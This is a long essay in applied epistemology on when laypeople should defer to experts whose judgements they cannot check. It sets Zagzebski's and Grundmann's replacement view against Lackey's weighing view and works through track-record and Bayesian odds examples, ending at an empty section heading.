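# When should laypeople defer to experts whose judgements they cannot check?

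## Checking a claim and checking its source

Engineers work out whether a new bridge will carry a car by calculating loads, spans and the strength of steel. A typical driver could not follow those calculations, but can still find out who did them and how earlier bridges by people with the same training have held up. Most people cross with much less evidence than that, assuming that somebody competent was in charge.

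People defer when they believe or act on a judgement because of who made it, and not because they have assessed the reasons for it. Everyone does this constantly, with doctors, mechanics and engineers. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, explains that nobody has the time, and often nobody has the capacity, to become expert in more than a very few fields. A layperson is someone who lacks the training to judge a given question directly, so an engineer who is an expert on bridges can be a layperson on medical questions.

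The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* finds the worry about deference in Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates asks how a layperson could tell whether a supposed expert really is one, and in John Locke, who valued intellectual self-reliance and had strong doubts about relying on authority. The worry has recently taken a new form because some AI systems now produce work that the people responsible for them cannot judge without help.

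### Two ways to check

The driver could try to check the claim by examining the evidence and reasoning for it to see whether it is true, which here would mean redoing the load calculations. Or the driver could check the source by judging whether whoever made the claim is likely to be right, based on their training, past accuracy, motives and what others think of them. Science educators make much the same distinction. *Third-hand evaluation of science-related information* (2025) uses "first-hand evaluation" for assessing the quality of claims and "second-hand evaluation" for assessing the credibility of sources.

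The driver can check only the source, and philosophers disagree about whether that check gives any real grounds for belief. John Hardwig held that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, replied by distinguishing two sets of reasons. The engineer has reasons R for thinking that the bridge will hold, and the driver has few or none of them. But the driver may have different reasons, R\*, for thinking that the engineer's reasons are good, and these need not be about steel.

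Goldman uses a simple case to show that facts about a speaker can give a hearer reason to believe a claim. Someone in the street asserts a sophisticated mathematical proposition, which the hearer understands but has never considered. The speaker might be a mathematics professor whom the hearer knows, or a nine-year-old child. The hearer plainly has better grounds for believing the professor, even though the proposition and the hearer's command of mathematics are the same in both cases. Knowledge about the speaker can also take grounds away. Suppose someone resting in a parked car with closed eyes hears a voice describing the make and colour of each passing car, then looks up and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. The listener immediately loses the grounds for believing the descriptions, before comparing any of them with the traffic.

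A driver who trusts an engineer seems to have evidence for what he believes, because a reliable person's saying that something is true is itself evidence that it is true. Worsnip makes this point in *Deference to Experts*, a survey of the debate. Some early defenders of deference described the driver as believing without evidence, and Worsnip thinks their notion of evidence was too narrow. This seems right, and it makes the driver's trust much less mysterious, since he has ordinary evidence about people instead of girders.

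A driver who checks the source instead of the claim does not learn why the bridge stands up. The driver also would not notice a mistake in the engineer's calculations, and so would be wrong whenever the engineer was.

### Esoteric and exoteric statements

How much a layperson can check depends on the kind of statement. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if it belongs to a field of expertise and a layperson cannot tell from personal knowledge whether it is true. Exoteric statements are ones a layperson can check. Some esoteric statements use terms a layperson does not know, such as a remark about the section modulus of a girder. Others use only ordinary words. A driver can understand the statement "This bridge will carry a forty-tonne lorry" but has no way to tell whether it is true.

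Laypeople can gain only so much from listening to an expert's argument, because it usually consists largely of esoteric statements, which they cannot verify. They also cannot easily judge how strongly the premises, if true, support the conclusion, because that too takes training.

Goldman warns that a statement is esoteric or exoteric only relative to somebody's position, which can change. His example is the statement that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. For ordinary people in the year 2000 it was esoteric, and they could only have guessed whether it was true. On the day itself, anyone in Santa Fe will be able to check it by looking up. Similarly, the owner of a broken air-conditioning system does not know before the repair which treatment will fix it, but can feel afterwards whether the air is cold.

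A layperson can check a source by checking its older claims, which have become easy to assess since the source made them. If someone repeatedly makes statements that others cannot assess at the time, and the statements later prove right, a layperson can infer that the speaker has some special way of knowing, without learning what it is.

However, laypeople can check some expert predictions by their outcomes more easily than others. When a bridge has carried lorries for a week, everyone can see that it bears their weight, but they learn very little about how it will withstand corrosion or the worst flood in a century. Grundmann, in a later chapter also titled *Experts*, points out that whole subjects, including history, mathematics and philosophy, do not make predictions of this kind, and adds that scientists confirm many predictions in laboratories, with results that outsiders often cannot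 read.

### What makes someone an expert

Goldman defines experts whose business is making judgements, leaving aside those whose accomplishment is a skill, such as violinists and billiards players. Experts in his sense have more true beliefs about a field, or fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people. Where nearly everyone is badly wrong, someone could meet that standard just by avoiding a few common errors, so Goldman also requires a substantial body of true beliefs, a threshold he admits is vague. Finally, an expert must be able to use this knowledge to answer new questions correctly. Someone who had memorised the load tables for every existing bridge but could do nothing with a new design would not qualify.

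Grundmann gives two cases for the absolute requirement. Ptolemy was an expert astronomer in his own time, though schoolchildren now know that the earth goes round the sun. Franz Gall, who claimed to read personality from the shape of the skull, was never an expert, because nobody can do that competently.

Grundmann also finds faults in the definition. "Fewer false beliefs" is a poor test, since a person who never thinks about bridges has hardly any false beliefs about them, while a working engineer with opinions on thousands of details may have many. Someone who suspends judgement on almost everything can also have very few false beliefs and be no use to anyone. Grundmann's most telling case is Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but has a close friend, Andrew, a world-famous mathematician who answers whatever Max asks. Max can therefore give a true answer to almost any mathematical question,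 but he is not a mathematician. Grundmann concludes that an expert must have more of the relevant evidence than most people, reason from it better than they do, and be good enough at the subject on that basis.

Goldman requires experts to be skilled at answering new questions, which may already exclude Max. But Goldman also lets experts consult outside apparatus and data banks, and it is not obvious why an obliging friend should count differently. Even if Max is not an expert, a layperson with a mathematical question would do well to ask him. Laypeople need a source that is likely to be right, and expertise matters to them because it is the usual reason a source is right. For most purposes, Goldman's definition is good enough if it is read as requiring experts to do the reasoning themselves. On this reading, an expert knows far more truths in a field than most people do and can use that knowledge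 to answer new questions in it.

Being an expert is different from being known as one. Goldman uses "reputed expert" for someone who is widely believed to be an expert, rightly or wrongly. Grundmann notes that some geniuses go unrecognised, while some charlatans have large followings.

Deferring to experts is harder than it sounds, because people with a reputation for expertise don't always have it. Worsnip describes a dilemma. If experts are the people publicly recognised as authorities, anyone can find them, but some will be misinformed, biased or lying. If experts are the people who really do tend to be right, deferring to them is sound, but a layperson may not be able to identify them. As a compromise, Worsnip tentatively suggests treating publicly recognised experts as experts unless there are strong positive reasons to think them unreliable. The driver roughly follows this rule. It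 is sensible only in fields where public standing and accuracy usually go together, and whether they do in a given field is a factual question that a definition of "expert" can't settle.

### Reliable about what

Reliability is the share of a source's judgements, on a stated kind of question, that are correct. The kind of question must be stated because a source can be reliable on one kind and unreliable on a similar one. The psychologists Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for intuitive expertise*, give the example of financial analysts, who may be skilled at judging whether a firm will do well commercially without being able to judge whether its shares are underpriced. The two questions sound similar, and the same analyst will answer both with equal confidence. But if public information showed that a share was about to rise, buyers would already have pushed up its price, so analysts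 have little they can use to predict a further rise. Kahneman and Klein think that professionals are typically skilled at some of their tasks and not at others, and that professionals and onlookers alike have difficulty seeing where the skill ends.

An expert's overall accuracy can hide poor accuracy on the kind of question a layperson is asking. Suppose an analyst answers ninety questions about firms' prospects and gets 95 per cent of them right, then answers ten about share prices and gets half of them right. The analyst's overall score is 90.5 per cent, but a client who relies on that score when asking about a share price will get an answer that is as likely to be wrong as right.

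### Who is an expert, how far to believe them, and what to do

A layperson who has identified an expert still has to decide how much weight the expert's word deserves on a particular point and, separately, whether to act on it, given how bad a mistake would be. People often overlook these questions once they know that someone is an expert.

Grundmann describes Peter Duesberg as a famous virologist who later disputed that a virus causes AIDS. A layperson who believed him about this just because he was an expert would have been badly wrong. Other virologists disagreed with him, and that bears on how much weight his view deserved on this question, whatever his earlier achievements. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* argues more generally that being an expert is different from having the authority to be believed on a particular judgement, so a layperson who can recognise experts may still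 not know when to believe them.

Acting on a claim can require more confidence than believing it. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, compared two claims from industrial quality control, that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient and that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles is not defective. We would want much more confidence before accepting the claim about the drug, because an error could kill someone. In the bridge example, suppose that everything the driver knows about the engineers supports 99.9 per cent confidence in whatever they say. That is ample for believing that the new route saves ten minutes, but far too little for driving across, since nobody should accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of a collapse to save ten minutes. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, observes that the stakes also affect whom people should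 rely on, and that someone whose life depends on the answer will choose an authority more carefully.

Deciding what to do also depends on values, about which the expert may have no special authority. An engineer can estimate the chance that a bridge will fail, but how much risk is worth running for a shorter journey is not an engineering question. Worsnip gives the example of an epidemiologist in the Covid-19 pandemic, who may know how the virus spreads without being an expert on how to balance infection against the harm that isolation does to people's mental health.

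### Two disputes

Philosophers who accept all of this still disagree about what a layperson should do with an expert's judgement. On the replacement view, the judgement should replace the layperson's own reasons on the question. Philosophers call this preemption, and its best-known defender is Linda Zagzebski. On the weighing view, also called the total evidence view, the judgement is strong evidence that the layperson should combine with everything else they know. Suppose the driver notices a crack in a bridge pier, and an inspector who has seen the crack says the bridge is safe. The driver's own reading of the crack should now count for nothing on the replacement view, but it still counts on the weighing view, though perhaps for very little.

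The other dispute is over whether laypeople can tell who is reliable. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence they might use and is cautiously hopeful. According to Worsnip, Elizabeth Anderson thinks it is easy for laypeople to identify trustworthy experts on a subject like climate change, while Elijah Millgram and Thi Nguyen think it is hard for anyone who is not already an expert. The answer affects the argument over replacing and weighing, because laypeople who set aside all their own reasons on a question have nothing to fall back on if they have picked the wrong expert.

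## The view that an expert's judgement should replace your own

On the replacement view, the driver should stop treating the crack in the pier as evidence once the inspector has called the bridge safe. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) restates the preemption thesis of her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*. The thesis is that an authority's belief in a claim p is a reason to believe p that "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p". By an authority, she means someone whom a person has carefully judged to be more likely than themselves to get the truth, so the thesis applies to a driver who has made that judgement about the inspector.

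Zagzebski (2017), in *Trust in Others and Self-Trust*, explains that the replaced reasons can still support other beliefs. The crack, for example, remains a good reason to think that last year's photographs of the pier are out of date. Replacement applies only to questions on which the inspector is an authority.

Zagzebski counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities, as Anne Baril notes in a review of the 2012 book. These examples make the view easier to accept, since someone who feels cold in a room where a good thermometer reads 24 degrees believes the thermometer rather than settling on 20 as a compromise.

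### Raz's test

Zagzebski modelled her account on the work of Joseph Raz, a philosopher who asked what could entitle anyone to tell other people what to do. According to his "normal justification thesis", someone normally has authority over you if you will comply better with the reasons that already apply to you by following their directives than by trying to act on those reasons directly. For example, a ship's pilot passes this test if the crew, who want to avoid the rocks, do so more often by obeying the pilot than by reading the water themselves. A pilot who knew more than the crew but gave careless orders would fail it.

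Zagzebski offers two versions of the test for taking a belief on authority. In the first, I may take your belief if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to get a true belief and avoid a false one by believing what you believe than by working it out myself. In the second, I must judge that a belief I take from you is more likely to survive my own careful reflection, now and later, than one I work out myself. The layperson applies the test in both versions, so Zagzebski regards deference as part of governing oneself rather than as giving up independence.

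Zagzebski also has a deeper argument, which starts from self-trust. Nobody can show that their own senses and reasoning are reliable without using them, so everyone has to trust themselves to some extent. Consistency then requires them to trust other people, whose faculties are much like theirs, and some of those people are better placed to find the truth. Baril doubts the step from trusting oneself to trusting others. She reads Zagzebski as saying that the reason to trust oneself is that it avoids inner conflict, and that benefit need not extend to trusting others. If someone offers you a cupcake for trusting yourself, that gives you no reason to trust Joe, however similar his faculties are to yours. A layperson can accept Raz's test without this argument, because there is a simpler case for deference based on accuracy.

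### Keeping score

Keren's *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* examines in detail Raz's example of someone deciding whether to sell some shares. All they know about their financial adviser is that the adviser makes the right decision more often than they do. If they always follow the adviser, they will make mistakes only as often as the adviser does. If they sometimes follow their own judgement instead, they will do worse, because their own error rate in those cases is higher. Zagzebski applies the same reasoning to belief.

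Suppose an expert answers 100 yes-or-no questions about bridges and gets 95 right. A layperson accepts 90 of the answers but feels sure the other ten are wrong. The expert is right about nine of those ten. The layperson would score 95 by deferring on every question, but overruling the expert on those ten loses nine correct answers and gains one, for a score of 87.

The layperson's doubts in this example are somewhat informative. The expert is wrong on one of the ten questions the layperson doubts and on four of the other ninety, so a doubt more than doubles the chance of an error. But the expert is still nine times as likely to be right as wrong on the doubted questions. Overruling an expert on yes-or-no questions improves accuracy only if the expert is wrong more than half the time when the layperson objects, and that is hard to achieve when the expert makes only five mistakes in a hundred.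 Even a layperson who caught all five would end up with as many wrong answers as the expert if they also overruled five correct ones.

Jennifer Lackey, a critic of the replacement view, suggests following authorities unless one is certain they are wrong, which is what this layperson did. Grundmann, in *Facing Epistemic Authorities*, replies that a layperson's certainty is a poor guide. He draws on the psychologist David Dunning, who found that people feel confident in a judgement when they have explicit reasons for it, when it comes to them easily and when it fits what they already believe. Someone who knows very little about bridges can meet all three conditions and still be wrong.

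Grundmann admits that whether laypeople would do better with an exception like Lackey's is an empirical question. The doubts in the worked example are mostly mistaken by assumption, so the example does not settle it. If the layperson had felt sure only twice and been right both times, overruling the expert would have raised the score to 97.

A more cautious layperson might average the expert's opinion with their own, giving the expert's more weight. Grundmann gives a toy case in which this goes wrong. An expert is 55 per cent confident that a claim is true, and a layperson is only 10 per cent confident. The layperson considers the expert twice as trustworthy, so weights the expert's figure at two-thirds and their own at one-third. The weighted average is 40 per cent, so the layperson thinks the claim is probably false even though the more trustworthy person thinks it is probably true. But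 this result depends on the expert being only slightly above 50 per cent. If the expert were 95 per cent confident, the same weights would give about 67 per cent, and the layperson would still agree with the expert, but with much less confidence.

### Where belief differs from obedience

Keren agrees with Zagzebski that an expert's judgement can replace a layperson's reasons, and he thinks ordinary trust works this way. Parents do not trust a babysitter if they install cameras throughout the house as a precaution. Likewise, a speaker who says "trust me" cannot complain that the hearer believed him without weighing all the evidence. But Keren thinks Zagzebski relied too heavily on the comparison with political authority.

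A government can create reasons for action, as when it gives everyone a duty to drive on the left by ordering them to do so. An inspector cannot create reasons for belief in this way. If the inspector had no good grounds for calling a bridge safe, a driver who hears the verdict gets only a misleading reason to believe it. On Keren's account, experts pass on the support of reasons they already have.

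Keren also objects that being better than the alternative is enough to justify an action but not a belief. Someone who has to act can reasonably take the best option available, however poor it is. Keren imagines ignorant Al, who is very likely to be wrong if he works out an answer himself, and sophomore Sue, who is also very likely to be wrong, but slightly less so than Al. Sue passes the accuracy version of Zagzebski's test, yet Al would be foolish to believe her. Zagzebski saw this difficulty and conceded that her test was not sufficient without qualifications. Keren would also require the layperson to have grounds for thinking that the expert has good reasons. This requirement seems right, and it makes deference depend much more on what the layperson knows about the expert.

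His most damaging point is that somebody wondering what to believe can suspend judgement, whereas the owner of the shares must either sell or not sell, and failing to decide has the same result as not selling. In the worked example, the layperson could defer on the 90 questions and form no opinion on the ten.

| What the layperson does on the ten disputed questions | Right | Wrong | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
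| Defers to the expert | 95 | 5 | 0 |
| Overrules the expert | 87 | 13 | 0 |
| Suspends judgement | 86 | 4 | 10 |

A layperson who suspends judgement makes fewer mistakes than the expert, so Keren is right that complete deference is not always the best way to avoid error. But the layperson gives up nine true beliefs to avoid one false one. That is worthwhile only if a false belief is more than nine times as bad as a true belief is good. This might be so for someone about to drive a lorry across the bridge, but that weighting would be excessive for most questions. With a less accurate expert, the layperson would give up fewer true beliefs for each false one avoided.

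### When the expert has already considered your evidence

Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann defend a limited version of the replacement view with an argument that does not depend on scores. They think that learning an expert's view undercuts the layperson's own reasons, which is different from outweighing them. Suppose some widgets look red to a factory worker, and a colleague then mentions that a red lamp is shining on them. The colleague has given no evidence that the widgets are some other colour, but their red appearance is no longer a reason to think they are red.

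Grundmann illustrates how an expert can have the same effect with Bryan, who is exceptionally good at mental arithmetic. Asked for the sum of 175,998 and 22,453, he takes a few seconds to answer 198,451. Someone slower could do the sum too. If they get the same answer, nothing changes, and if they get a different one, they have probably made a mistake. Grundmann's general argument runs as follows:

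1. The layperson has good grounds to think that the expert's judgement is a rational response to the evidence.
2. The layperson also has good grounds to think that the expert has already considered the layperson's evidence.
3. So if the layperson reaches a different judgement, it is probably irrational.
4. If the layperson uses their own evidence as well as the expert's judgement, they will either end up agreeing with the expert, in which case the evidence made no difference, or move away from the expert, which is probably a mistake.
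5. The layperson therefore cannot rationally use that evidence to decide the question.

Suppose the inspector, after examining the crack, is 99 per cent confident that the bridge is safe. A driver who adopts that figure and then lowers it to 90 because of the crack has counted the crack twice.

This argument also seems to answer Keren's point about suspending judgement. An inspector who has considered the crack and still believes that the bridge is safe has decided that the evidence is good enough for belief. A driver who suspends judgement because of the crack disagrees with the inspector about whether the evidence is good enough, and is again probably the one who is wrong.

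Grundmann limits the argument to cases where the layperson has no reason to think that they have evidence the expert lacks, that the expert is speaking outside their own field, or that the evidence allows more than one rational answer. If the driver saw the crack widen after the inspection, that observation still counts as evidence.

The assumption that experts have considered the layperson's evidence is the hardest to rely on in practice. Grundmann says they need to have considered the noteworthy kinds of evidence laypeople have, not every detail. This is no problem for Bryan, because the two numbers are all the evidence there is. But a doctor may know what a rash usually means without knowing that this patient has one. A patient who realises that the doctor doesn't know about the rash may still use it as evidence, but patients often cannot tell which details the doctor has taken into account.

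The argument also relies on the disputed principle that it is irrational for someone to keep a conclusion if they have good evidence that they reasoned badly, even if their reasoning was perfect. Grundmann supports this with the case of a person who has a valid mathematical proof and then learns from a trustworthy source that they have inhaled a gas that makes bad proofs seem good. He thinks this person should stop believing the result. Other philosophers disagree, and he acknowledges that the principle needs more defence than he gives it.

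Constantin and Grundmann deny that they are recommending blind trust, because a person who trusts blindly has no reasons for trusting. On their view, a layperson needs grounds for regarding somebody as an authority and keeps using those grounds after deferring. Once the inspector has given a judgement, the driver can no longer use the crack as evidence, but can still notice that the inspector is drunk or works for the firm that built the bridge. Similarly, people who knew no virology could reject Duesberg's claim about AIDS, because they could find out that other scientists had considered his arguments and remained unconvinced. In *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking*, Grundmann (2026) develops this approach into a book-length defence of the replacement view.

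### Four thousand pills an hour

The replacement view seems badly mistaken when an expert says something absurd. Zagzebski discusses a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of their life. Nearly everyone would refuse, and it seems obvious that they should. Zagzebski agrees, but replies that the patient can stop regarding the doctor as an authority.

Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, thinks that she cannot give this reply. If the doctor's word means that the patient's own medical reasons no longer count, the patient cannot use those reasons to reject the doctor's judgement. Similarly, the worker who has been told about the red lamp cannot refute the colleague by looking again and seeing that the widgets look red.

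Grundmann's own solution is that an expert's judgement replaces only those reasons that belong to the expert's field. The layperson can still use logic, the meanings of words, knowledge from other fields and information about what other experts think. He goes through eight outrageous claims to see whether a layperson could reject them on such grounds, including these:

| Outrageous claim | Grounds for rejecting it |
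|---|---|
| A doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life | The patient would have heard of such prescriptions if doctors gave them, so other doctors probably disagree |
| A forecaster predicts that it will rain potatoes | Physics makes it very unlikely that wind would pick up potatoes, which grow underground |
| One of five friends sharing a €242 bill says that each owes €450 | A part cannot be larger than the whole |
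| A biologist defends a theory that contradicts itself | Logic |
| A pastor says that women are morally inferior to men | Other people with moral expertise disagree |

This saves the replacement view from the worst consequences, but some of the explanations are strained. Most patients would refuse the pills because they think so many would kill them, which is a medical reason, not because they have never heard of such a prescription. Grundmann also has to accept that it could be rational to believe the doctor when the other grounds are missing, as they would be if the patient lived in an isolated community and could not learn what other doctors thought. He adds that with so much at stake, the patient might need more opinions before believing or acting. He similarly concludes that members of an isolated community whose only moral authority is the pastor should accept the false claim about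 women. Many readers will think this counts strongly against the view.

Grundmann accepts this cost because many claims that sound absurd to laypeople are true. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host opens another door with no car behind it and lets the contestant switch to the remaining one. About 85 per cent of people stay with their first choice, believing that the chances are equal, but switching raises the chance of winning from one-third to two-thirds. People also misjudge what would happen if a rope tied tightly around the equator were made 12 metres longer and held at an even height all the way round. They expect almost no gap beneath it, but the gap would be 1.9 metres, because adding 12 metres to a circle's circumference adds 12 divided by 2π to its radius. Someone who rejected every expert claim that felt obviously false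 would get both wrong.

These examples show that a feeling of absurdity is not enough to refute an expert, but they do not show that the feeling is useless, since the pills and the potatoes rightly seem absurd too. Grundmann allows that the feeling may be a reliable warning in normal conditions, but thinks it is biased against experts, whose views are often new and hard to follow.

### What the layperson still has to decide

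On the replacement view, laypeople must still decide whom to treat as an authority and on which questions. They can consider education, reputation, colleagues' opinions and signs of bribery, bias or tiredness, and even the opinions of other laypeople. In Grundmann's example, an expert is right 90 per cent of the time and 1,000 laypeople are each right slightly more than half the time. If the laypeople all reach the same answer independently, their shared answer outweighs the expert's. On a yes-or-no question, as few as 55 unanimous laypeople would be enough if each was right 51 per cent of the time and their errors were independent of one another and of the expert's.

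Laypeople keep authority over some questions. A doctor who has studied a brain scan cannot overrule a patient who feels severe pain, because the patient has a way of knowing about the pain that the doctor lacks.

Laypeople also have good reasons to keep thinking about the experts' subjects. If nobody practised, there would eventually be no new experts, and people who only defer never understand why their beliefs are true. Grundmann suggests that a student of mathematics should believe a theorem on an expert's word while trying to prove it independently. The attempted proof is not yet the student's basis for believing the theorem, but results that regularly match the expert's are a sign of growing competence.

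All of this assumes that the layperson has strong grounds to think someone is an expert. Grundmann concedes that in some real cases the evidence for this is weak or second-hand. The expert's word then only partly undercuts the layperson's own reasons, and the layperson may be entitled to reject an outrageous claim simply because it is outrageous. He suggests that most real cases may not be like this. But a driver who has never heard of the engineers and just assumes that somebody competent was in charge has little evidence about them.

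## The view that an expert's judgement should be weighed with your own evidence

On the weighing view, a crack in a bridge's pier is still evidence that the bridge is unsafe after an inspector has called it safe. Lackey, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, holds that people should never set aside all their own reasons when they rely on an expert, however good the expert is. But she accepts that an expert's word can sometimes outweigh everything else a layperson has. A driver will therefore usually cross the bridge whether she weighs the crack against the inspector's word or sets it aside. But if the inspector is wrong, she can use the crack as a reason to doubt him only if she still counts it as evidence.

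### Noticing a bad authority

Lackey's main objection is that the replacement view leaves people defenceless when they have chosen the wrong authority. Someone raised among white supremacists could sincerely judge that the group's teachers pass Zagzebski's test, because the beliefs they use to assess the teachers came from the group. They would then have to set aside whatever else they knew on the subject, including anything that showed the teachers were wrong.

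Lackey also worries about later evidence. Zagzebski holds that reasons from authority do not combine with ordinary evidence, and Lackey infers that no later evidence could then count against a belief held on authority. Followers also have little reason to seek out opposing opinions. If they eventually lose faith in the authority, they have almost nothing left on which to base their own view.

Jäger points out that this objection works only if people become authorities just by having followers who believe in them. If an authority must really be better placed to find the truth, racist teachers are not authorities, and nobody has a reason to replace their own evidence with what such teachers say. He concedes that this does not help people who cannot tell that they have chosen a bad teacher. Grundmann would still let a follower use logic, knowledge of other subjects and the opinions of other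 experts, but Jäger replies that all of these may fail in a thoroughly corrupted community. The teachers may make no logical mistakes, and there may be no dissenting experts to consult.

Weighing teachers' judgements with one's own evidence only partly protects followers from a group's errors. A follower whose evidence all comes from the group will still agree with it. Weighing helps when the follower gets evidence from outside the group, such as by meeting a neighbour who is nothing like the teachers' description.

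A competent expert can also be dangerous, which Lackey's later paper, *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, presents as a further problem for the replacement view. A doctor might, for example, pass off an assault as treatment. The patient may sense that this is not how doctors treat the condition, but that is a medical reason, and under the replacement view patients should not use their own medical reasons.

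### The expert as adviser

Lackey proposes that laypeople treat experts as advisers. Her model is the expert witness. The prosecution and the defence often call experts who disagree, and the jurors have to reach a verdict based on all the evidence. If an expert's testimony replaced the jurors' other reasons, there would be little point in having jurors.

An adviser should be able to explain a judgement and answer questions about it. Lackey imagines Matilda, a cancer specialist who was away when a patient's scans came back. A competent colleague read them and had time to tell her only that the diagnosis was pancreatic cancer. Matilda knows the diagnosis, but Lackey thinks she should not simply announce it to the patient, because she could not answer any questions about it. Lackey seems right about what patients want from doctors, but the example does not show that the patient should weigh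 the diagnosis against their own opinion, since the colleague's reading of the scans is just as accurate whoever passes it on.

Lackey also thinks advisers are easier to choose than authorities. Someone who cannot tell which of two experts is more reliable can still tell which one explains the issues clearly and listens to their concerns. These qualities may be most of what a hospital ethics consultant needs to help families through difficult decisions. They are much less useful when a question has a definite answer, because a patient and articulate engineer can still be wrong about whether a bridge is safe. Lackey keeps reliability as one requirement among several, but it has to be the main one for questions like this.

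One objection is that some laypeople know too little to treat anything as advice. A juror, for example, may have no idea how to assess a forensic scientist's testimony about gunshot residue. Lackey answers that the juror may have plenty of evidence about the scientist and none about residue, in which case weighing puts almost all the weight on the testimony. To an observer, this looks like blind trust. Jäger distinguishes uncompromising critics such as Lackey from moderate ones, himself included, who accept that replacement may be appropriate when a layperson is clueless and the authority is known to be highly reliable. The juror ends up with the same belief on either view.

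### When the expert agrees with you

Most discussions of deference assume that the layperson and the expert disagree. Jäger's *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) raises a problem about cases where they agree. Suppose you think you can see a red cardinal in a tree but are not quite sure, and an ornithologist confirms it. On the replacement view, you should stop basing your belief on what you saw, although you have just learned that you saw correctly. Jäger finds this perverse and doubts that people can do it.

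Zagzebski replied that the ornithologist had already noticed everything you could see, so your own glimpse adds nothing. Croce, in *Expert-Oriented Abilities vs. Novice-Oriented Abilities*, changes the example so that this reply no longer applies. You have lost your glasses, but you hear a song that you think is a red cardinal's. Your sister can see the bird clearly and says it is a red cardinal, though she has no idea what a red cardinal sounds like. She is better placed than you are, and you should believe her. But the song is separate evidence, and by combining it with her word you have better grounds than she does.

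Katherine Dormandy has a more general argument, which Jäger also sets out. Suppose an authority believes something and there is another good reason to believe it. Dormandy argues that if the authority's belief and the other reason are logically independent, and neither makes the other less likely, the claim is often more probable given both than given the authority's belief alone. Someone who sets the other reason aside is then less confident than they are entitled to be. Their belief also rests on the authority alone. If the ornithologist turned out to be an impostor, a person who had also recognised the song would still have a reason to think the bird was a cardinal.

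Defenders of replacement object that the authority has often already used *r*, so adding it again counts it twice. A numerical example makes it easier to see whether this is so and how much it matters.

### Weighing with odds

Bayes' rule is the correct way to combine pieces of evidence, and it is simplest when stated in odds. Odds of 3 to 1 on yes mean that yes is three times as probable as no, so its probability is 75 per cent. When you get new evidence, you multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that evidence if the answer is yes divided by its probability if the answer is no.

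Suppose a yes-or-no question starts at even odds, 1 to 1. An expert who is right 95 per cent of the time, whichever answer is true, says yes. The expert would say yes 95 per cent of the time if the answer were yes and 5 per cent of the time if it were no, so the likelihood ratio is 95 divided by 5, or 19. A layperson who is right 60 per cent of the time leans towards no. That leaning is 60/40, or 1.5, times as probable if the answer is no. If the two make their mistakes independently, the odds on yes are 19 divided by 1.5, or about 12.7 to 1, which is a probability of about 93 per cent.

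Over 100 such questions, the two would agree on 59, with the expert right on 57 of them, and disagree on 41, with the expert right on 38. A layperson who weighs correctly therefore never overrules the expert and gets 95 answers right, as someone who always defers would. This supports one of Lackey's replies to the track-record argument, that people can follow an expert every time without setting their own reasons aside, so long as the expert's word always outweighs them. The person who weighs also learns when the expert is more likely to be wrong. The error rate is about 3 per cent when they agree and 7 per cent when they disagree, and a lorry driver who is told that a bridge is safe might want to know which rate applies.

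Suppose that the layperson's leaning comes entirely from evidence the expert has already used, and that the expert is still right 95 per cent of the time when that evidence favours the other answer. The leaning then adds nothing, and the probability that the expert is right returns to 95 per cent. Both conditions are needed, because an expert who has used the evidence that worries the layperson, but says only "yes", may have found the question a close call because of it. An inspector who studies the crack and then puts the probability at 95 per cent removes that doubt.

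In a third version, the layperson knows something the expert does not. A doctor tells a patient that a drug is safe for them, but the patient remembers a severe reaction to it that is missing from their medical records. If this fact favours the drug being unsafe for them by 50 to 1, the odds that it is safe fall to 19 to 50, a probability of about 28 per cent.

| What the layperson adds to the expert's "yes" | Odds on yes | Probability of yes |
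|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19 to 1 | 95% |
| An independent leaning towards yes | 28.5 to 1 | 97% |
| An independent leaning towards no | 12.7 to 1 | 93% |
| A leaning based on evidence the expert has fully used | 19 to 1 | 95% |
| A fact the expert lacks, favouring no by 50 to 1 | 0.38 to 1 | 28% |

The objection about double counting is correct but limited. If *r* favours yes by 4 to 1 and the expert has already used it in reaching 19 to 1, multiplying the two gives 76 to 1, or nearly 99 per cent, which is too high. Jäger replies that *r* is a different reason from the fact that an expert believes something partly because of *r*. This is true, but different reasons can overlap, and the layperson should count the overlap only once.

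However, a layperson can add something even without any evidence of their own. In Grundmann's example of Bryan, a gifted mental arithmetician, a slower person who gets the same answer as Bryan is supposed to learn nothing from the agreement. But if they worked it out separately, their agreement is good evidence that Bryan did not make a mistake, since two people rarely make separate mistakes and arrive at the same wrong number. Agreement is evidence when one person would avoid an error the other makes, which can be the case even when they share the same evidence.

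The figures are also evidence against part of Dormandy's position. Dormandy thinks that a layperson should still count reasons that support the authority's belief but give no weight to reasons against it, because the authority has presumably dealt with them. But if the probability that the expert is right rises to 97 per cent when the layperson's leaning agrees with the expert's judgement, it must fall below 95 per cent when the two disagree. A layperson who was 97 per cent confident on the 59 agreed questions and 95 per cent confident on the other 41 would be about 96 per cent confident on average, but right only 95 per cent of the time.

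In *Making sense of epistemic authority*, Jarczewski (2025) asks whether people have any duty to believe experts if the replacement view is false. It seems that they often do, because they ought to follow their evidence, which includes the expert's reliability. Suppose a layperson who is right 60 per cent of the time thinks the answer is no, but knows that an expert who is right 95 per cent of the time says yes. The layperson should not conclude no on their own judgement alone, because overruling this expert takes evidence stronger than 19 to 1. Such evidence can build up gradually. If a follower who trusts a leader this much has three separate experiences, each favouring the opposite conclusion by 3 to 1, the odds against the leader's claim are 27 to 19, and the follower should think it more likely false than true.

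### Evidence the expert may not have

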